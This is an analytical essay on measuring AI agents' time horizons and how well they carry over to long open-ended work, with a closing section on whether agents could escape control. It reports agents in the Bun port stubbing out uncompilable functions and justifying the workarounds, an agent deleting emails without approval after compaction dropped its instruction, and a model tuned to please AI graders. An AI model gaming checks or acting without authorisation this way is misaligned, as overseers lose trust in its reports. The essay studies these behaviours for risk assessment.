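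*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to test how much errors in the human times would matter. METR treats each human time as exact, whereas the new analysis allows for the small number of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The confidence intervals became 14 per cent wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, presumably because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. If the human times for every task were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way.

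The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. So if people were too slow by the same factor on all tasks, Witkin would be right about the horizons but not about the trend.

A bias that varies with task length could change the trend. ErnestScribbler says stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, and asks METR for the data to test this. If they did, METR's times for long tasks are shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. In version 1.1, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, horizons have grown more slowly than the chart shows.

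Witkin's criticism of the tasks may be more damaging to the trend. About a third of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used, and found that 11 have public solutions and another 10 consist of public tasks without public solutions. A model that remembers a solution gets credit for a skill it may not have. Newer models have probably seen more of these solutions than older ones, which would make progress look faster than it is. METR also has private tasks, and it protects them by choosing a company that doesn't keep the data when it tests an open model through an outside company, but this doesn't help with tasks that are already public.

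He adds that the tasks are unrealistically tidy, and that no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half. METR had said much of this itself. The 30 per cent figure dates from early 2025, when the longest horizon of any model was about an hour, so it is weak evidence of how present models would do on the same tasks.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

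METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They used item-response theory, a method developed for school tests that estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, based on which questions each pupil got right. Here the AI models are the pupils and the tasks are the questions.

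They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models, that could bend to fit the data. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder than one that takes two minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both have improved tenfold on METR's chart.

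To check that the bend wasn't an accident of the data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group with a curve fitted to the other four. Their curve predicted the results better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the result changes the early part of the trend more than the estimates for present models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

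*BRIDGE* (2026) had fitted a straight line to the same relationship and reported that human time accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in difficulty. The two results are compatible, because a straight line can fit well over a range from seconds to a day and still miss a flat stretch in the middle.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability alone, leaving human time out of the final step. Once rescaled, this plot was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own improved time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at these tasks than of how long a task a model can complete. If so, it is still useful for judging whether models are improving, but less useful for judging whether a model can manage a month of connected work, because that requires the hours to be accurate.

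A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler's mathematical puzzles, which people solve by writing short programs. It also tried a different formula, in which a model's chance of success falls exponentially with the time a person needs. The two formulas gave similar rankings of the models and horizons of a similar order of magnitude. The paper recommends treating a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, not as a fixed property of the model, because it depends on the human baseline, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts.

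### Beyond a working week

Tasks in version 1.1 took people up to about 30 hours, so METR could not have used it to measure a horizon of a working week. The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. It also adds more open-ended tasks, and models did worse when these called for judgment, according to a Newsroom America report on an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

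Timing people on very long tasks is expensive. At the hourly rates METR paid for its earlier human attempts, four people working on one 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses, and some of them would probably fail. The lengths given for the longest tasks therefore probably depend more on estimates than those for shorter tasks do. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier against expecting the straight-line relationship to continue at greater lengths. The curve might steepen, or it might flatten again, in which case a model could go from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon with little real improvement.

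A working week fits the earlier trend. If task length doubles every 3.6 months from the 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reaches about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But this is weak confirmation, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran up to 66 hours and already included a working week.

If the trend continued, the 50 per cent horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month of about 170 hours in seven and a half months, or in about fifteen months at the slower rate of the original chart. An error of 2.3 times in the human times, the size ErnestScribbler considered, would shift the date by a little over four months at the faster rate. Unless the error grows with the length of the task, the dispute over the human baselines is thus mostly about whether models reach a given length this year or next. Naam's more basic objection, in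 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that the tasks AI completes inside companies are much shorter than such extrapolations predict.

A developer also can't show that a model is unable to complete a month-long dangerous project just by showing that its 50 per cent horizon is shorter than a month. A model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at about a fifth or a third of month-long tasks of the kind METR sets, depending on which of the two slopes from the cheating example is used. Since models tend to succeed at a given task either every time or never, this could mean that the model can do some month-long tasks reliably. To show that the dangerous project isn't one of them, the developer would have to test the model on that project or something very close to it.

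## Whether test results carry over to open-ended work in the world

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check for success, but much of people's ordinary work has neither. A bid for power would also come without clear instructions. If agents do far worse at ordinary work than on tests, a time horizon of a week overstates how close they are to running a long project. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well agents do the work of the companies' own staff, so we can now compare test results with performance at ordinary work.

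### What the tests leave out

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and acknowledged at the start of the paper that the real-world meaning of benchmark results is unclear. The paper also lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in his case against the chart. A program scores every task, so answers must take a form it can check, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. No task involves other autonomous agents, so the AI being tested never has to coordinate or compete with one. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few have severe penalties for mistakes.

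Someone running a shop faces all of these difficulties. Lee adds that people at work sometimes don't know which task needs doing, change their goals along the way, and disagree afterwards about whether they did the job well.

Slow feedback makes models harder to train as well as to test. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. METR also needs quick checks to score models, so its tests probably measure the kind of work that models do best.

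Some real projects, however, suggest that the tests understate what agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a member of METR's staff, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a very large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the agents' measured time horizons would suggest. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly found that agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, as in finding security flaws or making a program run faster.

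An agent that writes a compiler can run it on thousands of programs and see which ones it compiles incorrectly. It gets that feedback in seconds, however long the whole project takes. So the length of a project may matter less than whether the agent can check its work along the way.

### What OpenAI's agents do unaided

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

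The rates varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

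| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Agents did best at watching or explaining things and worst at building things that other systems would depend on. Task length may explain part of the difference, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing software to serve a model to millions of users.

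These rates depend on how success is judged. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, explains how the company judged it at the time. An AI agent classified the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, leaving out those whose outcome was uncertain. According to Naam, who has analysed both reports, OpenAI updated its method for the November one, so a difference between the two sets of figures needn't mean that the agents changed.

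Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly distort a success rate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 23 clearly succeed, 27 clearly fail and the other 50 are hard to judge. The reported success rate would be 46 per cent (23 of the 50 clear cases), while the true rate could be anywhere from 23 to 73 per cent. Open-ended tasks are presumably the hardest to judge, so leaving out uncertain outcomes tilts the sample towards checkable work, much as a benchmark does.

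An AI judge may also overrate an agent's work. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression of a model released after the October data, but an AI classifier could easily overrate work in this way.

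OpenAI warns that its staff may also have given agents different work as the models improved, which could hide progress or exaggerate it. For example, suppose agents complete 50 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones, and 60 per cent of their tasks are easy. Their overall success rate is 34 per cent. They then improve to 70 and 30 per cent, but their users, encouraged by this, now give them hard tasks 80 per cent of the time. The overall rate rises only to 38 per cent, although the agents have gained 20 percentage points on both kinds of task.

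Staff could also learn which jobs agents handle well and stop giving them the others, which would raise the rate even if the agents stayed the same. In September, OpenAI said that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which makes it more likely that the figures understate progress. But OpenAI groups tasks by length, so this would happen only if the tasks within each group became harder.

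### Sixteen minutes or two hours

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that this data shows the famous charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes, while agents at Google do so at tasks of about nine minutes. Google's figures cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

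Naam compares these lengths with those predicted from benchmark scores. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points on this index corresponded to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By this rule, the expected horizon is roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the corresponding lengths. He finds that the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast progress, overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

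Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the one the company's data gives directly, because he raises the success rate to allow for failures that weren't the model's fault. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes break. This adjustment favors the benchmarks, and he says his overall conclusions hold whatever one assumes about these failures.

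It would be unfair to compare his 16 minutes with the working week that leading models can reportedly manage on METR's tasks, because the week is presumably a 50 per cent horizon. OpenAI's published rates give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month. The curves give these horizons:

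| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

A curve through two points is crude, and the 80 per cent horizons lie far outside the range of the tasks used to calculate them. The October value matches Naam's partly by luck, because he adjusted the success rates and this calculation uses them unadjusted. But the table shows that the same success rates can imply fast or slow growth, depending on which horizon is used. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tests. The 80 per cent horizon doubled only about every 19 months. Naam emphasises how slowly OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew between June and October, and he may well be right about that, but the same may not be true of agents' ability in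 general.

The 80 per cent horizon grows slowly in this calculation because the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattens the curve. Failures unrelated to task length could also flatten it. A vague request can ruin a ten-minute task as easily as a six-hour one, and if enough requests are vague, agents will rarely reach 80 per cent at any length.

For example, if 10 per cent of the tasks in each group were impossible, leaving them out would raise the October horizon from 16 minutes to about 26. If the share were 20 per cent, the horizon would be about 44 minutes, which is still far less than nine hours. The result therefore depends heavily on the share of impossible tasks, which is hard to measure. Naam has already made a correction of his own, so this one can't be applied to his figure.

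The best defense of the test results is that most of the gap could come from comparing AI with two different kinds of people. METR estimates how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that METR would count as nine hours might take one of them less than an hour. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks from a factor of 33 to about 3 at OpenAI and from 41 to about 4 at Google. Ten is the top of the range, though, and Naam is right that even this doesn't close the gap.

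The benchmark side of his comparison is also partly a projection. The longest 80 per cent horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. His larger ratio holds only if the relationship between the index and the time horizon continues beyond the models METR had measured.

Ratios of task lengths can mislead. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better. Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty between two and 30 minutes in METR's tasks. If OpenAI's work resembles those tasks, we can learn almost nothing from the difference between nine minutes and 16, and a small improvement in the models could lengthen the 80 per cent horizon a lot.

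A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If horizons for real work doubled every 3.6 months, agents would close it in about a year and a half. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. The rough calculation above supports this, with the gap growing slowly at 50 per cent success and fast at 80 per cent.

Agents can often complete tasks much longer than 16 minutes. OpenAI estimates that they succeed at 46 per cent of tasks that take two to four hours. If a task of two hours and 40 minutes were a chain of ten 16-minute pieces, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success, agents would finish it only 11 per cent of the time. Either agents recover from many of their mistakes, or they are reliable at some tasks and nearly always fail at others, as METR found in its own tests.

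### Work that calls for judgment

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included several judgment tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The result for the evaluations is striking because designing evaluations is part of the research that AI companies hope to automate. The designs may still have had some value, though. A model that produces a sensible design with one serious flaw is much closer to doing the job than one that produces a completely confused design, even if neither design is useful. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that the models had difficulty with open-ended work.

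OpenAI's staff describe a similar weakness. They think they are still better than AI at choosing promising research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They attribute most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. However, some who work on the early stage of training said they had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

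People may overrate their own contribution, but the records of what agents do support their account. According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text agents produced. Agents have therefore had little chance to show whether they can do such planning. Researchers may prefer to do it themselves, so the small fraction doesn't show that agents are bad at it.

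Zvi describes a more basic failure of judgment in GPT-6.2 Astra. He says the model can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants, so it often does more than it was asked to. He found that most feedback on the model was negative. A test with precise instructions wouldn't detect this difficulty, because the model wouldn't have to guess what the user wants.

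METR's June report found that agents did significantly worse at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. An agent would need all of these abilities to keep power against people's wishes, though not to write a compiler, so this finding supports the calm view better than a short time horizon does. But models have improved quickly since June.

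### How much people still steer

According to the Russian report, OpenAI's agents now run for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, up 11-fold from 0.5. A workday here is eight hours of continuous running. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10 per cent ran at least 16.

We can't tell from these totals how long any one agent kept going. An average of 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours of running time, which could come from four agents that each worked for about 12 hours or from several hundred that each worked for a few minutes. We also can't tell how much of the work was any good.

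In the September data, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months. An intervention might be a small correction or a rescue, and some of the agents might have succeeded without it. But counting every finished task as proof that an agent can work alone will overestimate what agents can do on their own.

Agents can still be extremely useful. When OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. An agent that fails half the time is worth having if a person can spot the failures quickly and try again. The heaviest users were spending about $23,000 a day at list prices, so OpenAI presumably considers the agents worth the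 money.

Whether all this activity speeds up research is less clear. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But they measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, so their result doesn't settle whether the gains carry over to open-ended work. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

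A researcher who wants a working program will correct an agent that misunderstands the request, fix its broken tools and let it try again after a mistake. An agent trying to escape its developer's control couldn't count on this help. OpenAI's figures for unaided work are therefore a better guide to how such an attempt would go than the number of projects its researchers finish with agents, though even the unaided agents work among people who want them to succeed.

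## Why long runs fail, and how the limit is being lifted

An agent that works without help has nobody to catch its mistakes, and a longer job gives it more chances to make one. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from an error. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, which falls to one half after about 69 steps if p is 99 per cent and after about 693 steps if p is 99.9 per cent.

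So a gain of less than one percentage point in the success rate per step lets an agent finish jobs ten times as long, although the two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain how the tasks models can finish may keep getting longer while scores on short tests barely move.

The formula assumes that an agent is equally reliable throughout a run and never repairs a mistake. Neither is quite true of real agents.

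### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To separate bad planning from slips in carrying out a plan, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

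The models also became less accurate per turn as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was fully correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so the length of the record didn't explain their decline. When the record contained errors, even the largest models made more errors themselves. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a list of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another wrong answer. Arike and colleagues gave a similar explanation for goal drift.

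Models that reason before they answer did not show this effect. In reasoning mode, the Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every addition were an independent step, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750. The test probably overstates the models' reliability somewhat, because they can add numbers in groups and in any order, whereas most long jobs have steps that depend on earlier ones.

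A wrong total in an agent's record is also easier to ignore than a mistake that has changed something outside it. If an agent deleted the wrong file and its scaffold then removed the error from the record, the agent would go on planning as if the file still existed. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that removing an error from the record makes things worse if the damage remains.

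### Does an agent have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord applied the idea of accumulating errors to METR's results. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its 50 per cent time horizon is then like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

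The horizon for any other success rate q follows from the 50 per cent horizon:

horizon at q = 50% horizon × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, the 90 per cent horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, divides the horizon by about ten.

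Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit this rule. METR first estimated its 50 per cent horizon at 289 minutes, which the new test suite later raised to 320. From the 289-minute estimate, Ord's rule predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

Some of this gap may be noise, since METR had few long tasks. The lower figure also falls between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty. If a model succeeds at about 80 per cent of tasks in that range, a tiny change in its results could move its 80 per cent horizon from one end to the other. But other models' 80 per cent horizons are also shorter than Ord's rule predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper,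 found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, while the rule predicts about three times.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's analysis that used a more flexible formula:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and s sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord first proposed. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The fitted values of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The table applies the formula to Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes.

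| Value of k | Predicted 80% horizon | Predicted 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 0.48 (chosen to match METR's 27 minutes) | 27 minutes | 2 seconds |

Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to that of humans, which would have explained the gap. Its estimated k was similar to that of other agents, and he says he is puzzled. The last column shows why any estimate of very high reliability is hard to trust. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than this one, and Ord notes that it gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times longer.

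### Easy tasks or steadier agents?

If the failure rate really fell during a task, an agent that had got through the first few hours would be increasingly likely to finish. That would worry anyone who relies on agents failing at long projects. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish that the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

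Suppose an agent's half-life is ten hours on half of the tasks and thirty minutes on the other half, and that its failure rate is constant within each group. It will succeed at 59 per cent of one-hour tasks, 38 per cent of four-hour tasks and 29 per cent of eight-hour tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, 38 per cent at four hours would mean only 15 per cent at eight. The agent seems to get steadier on longer tasks because it already fails at nearly all of the hard ones by four hours, so most of the further decline comes from the easy ones, where its success rate falls slowly.

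Zhao uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the two-hour success should be more likely, and if it rises, less likely.

In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which this test clearly pointed to a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older data, it pointed to a rising rate. The newer data were less clear, and when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed a rise. The test also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, which the data can't confirm. An apparent rise might mean that errors compound, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI. To distinguish between these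 explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Recovery can matter as much as accuracy. If an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes in time, only one step in a thousand ruins the job. It then has an even chance of completing a job of about 693 steps instead of 69, the same gain as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none.

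Agents have become better at correcting their mistakes. METR's staff read a sample of failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. *EdgeBench* (2026) studied five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in 12-hour runs on tasks that gave them scores. The stronger agents produced a version they could submit, saved their best result, made small changes and undid the ones that failed. The weaker agents relied too much on their own rough checks, or changed several unrelated things at once.

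Undoing a failed change is easy when a score drops right afterwards, but much harder when an agent has to work out for itself where things went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models could find the point of failure in records of agents' work. The models were least accurate on the longest records, even among records of the same kind of work. They were far better at telling whether a run had failed at all.

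According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. The survey also discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to fix through self-correction. If this is right, agents will still need outside checks, such as a compiler or a test, even as models improve.

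### What gets lost on the way

Long runs also outgrow a model's context window. Even before the window is full, models overlook material in the middle of a long text and do worse as the text gets longer. Developers call this "context rot". Information from one session carries over to the next only if the agent or its scaffold writes it down.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the record and the agent continues from the summary alone. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this as a routine part of long runs, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary leaves out never reaches the model again. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summaries stay about the same length however long the record is. A longer record therefore presumably loses more detail.

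Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested how much summarising harms an agent's work. They had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, and varied the point at which the agents had to summarise. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, even though GPT-5.4 summarised at least 15 times per run at the lowest setting. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers when it had to summarise more often. They ran each task only twice per setting, but the results make sense because the agents could reread their work on disk after each summary.

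The agents' rules were not saved on disk. The instructions for the program-building tasks included three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

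Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before the record of the session was summarised. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after the summary cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. The agent was gpt-oss-120b, which is much weaker than the best models of 2026.

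Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17 per cent of such instructions on average. Two simple methods that didn't use a language model to write a summary kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7 to 98 per cent, depending on the setting.

Repeated summaries make the loss worse. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put 20 unusual project requirements into a conversation and summarised it three times in a row. On average, 46 per cent of the requirements survived intact. The model went back to ordinary defaults without mentioning that anything was missing.

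An agent can therefore lose track of the limits on a job while still doing the job quite well. It may then take actions that nobody authorised without having planned to, and a test that scores only the finished work won't detect this.

### Notes, checks and fresh agents

The evidence on written notes is mixed. Salle and colleagues saved the whole record to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Wang and colleagues had more success with a program that collects the user's instructions separately and adds them to every summary, preserving over 90 per cent of the instructions. A likely reason for the difference is that text in the summary is always in the model's input, while a saved file helps only if the model opens it.

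Dividing a job among fresh agents keeps each record short, but how large a job this method can handle reliably depends on how well each piece is checked. Suppose a job has 100 pieces and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. Without checks, the chance that all 100 are right is about 1 in 38,000. If a test catches every failure and each piece gets up to three attempts, each by a fresh agent, the chance rises to 90 per cent. If the test misses one failure in ten, it drops to 31 per cent.

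Running many agents in parallel saves time but does little for reliability if they all attempt the same thing. Sinha and colleagues had models answer several times and took the most common answer, which lengthened the runs only slightly. *The Horizon Gap* says that researchers have put far more effort into adding agents than into helping a single agent correct its errors, although error correction seems the harder problem.

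### How Claude translated Bun

The best-documented case that combines these remedies is the translation of Bun, a program for running and testing JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes the work, which took place over 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used Claude for the translation. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he also describes much that went wrong.

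Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, which had caused many crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the work went like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
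2. Claude translated three files as a trial.
3. It then translated all 1,448 files. For each, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections.
4. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them as a list of jobs.
5. The agents fixed failures in Bun's existing tests until every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

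Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are programs that give agents tasks and pass on the results. At peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

The whole job would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and the team fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

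People contributed more than "one engineer" might suggest. Sumner decided to move Bun to Rust, to have the agents translate everything at once, and to have them copy the old design closely. The old program served as an exact specification for the new one. People had also already built a test suite that makes more than a million checks. It worked equally well on the new version because it was written in TypeScript.

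Sumner also supervised the agents for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a folder began to undo one another's work, and he had Claude change the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject such code, and the problem went away within hours. Before accepting the result, he read much of the code and made sure the tests were really running.

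The port shows that developers can complete a very long project using agents that each do a small part, if the goal is precise and the checks are good. It doesn't show that Claude had a time horizon of 6,000 hours, which is roughly what three engineers work in a year. The agents had help throughout, and much of the work could be divided up in a way that METR's long tasks can't.

### One long agent or a chain of short ones

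The system that translated Bun was a chain of short-lived agents, none of which needed an aim beyond its current file, error or failing test. The plan lasted 11 days because it was in the guide, the workflows and Sumner's head.

A single agent that runs for days works in a similar way, because after each summary it has only a text record of its earlier work, much as a new agent would. The main difference is that Sumner made the important decisions about Bun, while an agent left alone for days has to make them itself.

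The Bun port partly supports the view that present agents pose little risk. It is evidence that companies can complete long projects without giving any agent a long planning horizon. People can read the plan, change it and stop the work between pieces. The port also weakens Soares's argument a little, since the persistence he thought long tasks require came largely from the workflows and their supervisor.

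But it weakens the argument that a model is safe because it can't do long tasks. A test of one copy working alone would not have shown what 64 copies could do with good workflows and a supervisor. Claude also wrote and edited the workflows at Sumner's request, so the main thing it would still have to take over from him is judging when the process had gone wrong. A system in which a model also did that could pursue an aim for months, even if each copy ran for only a few minutes.

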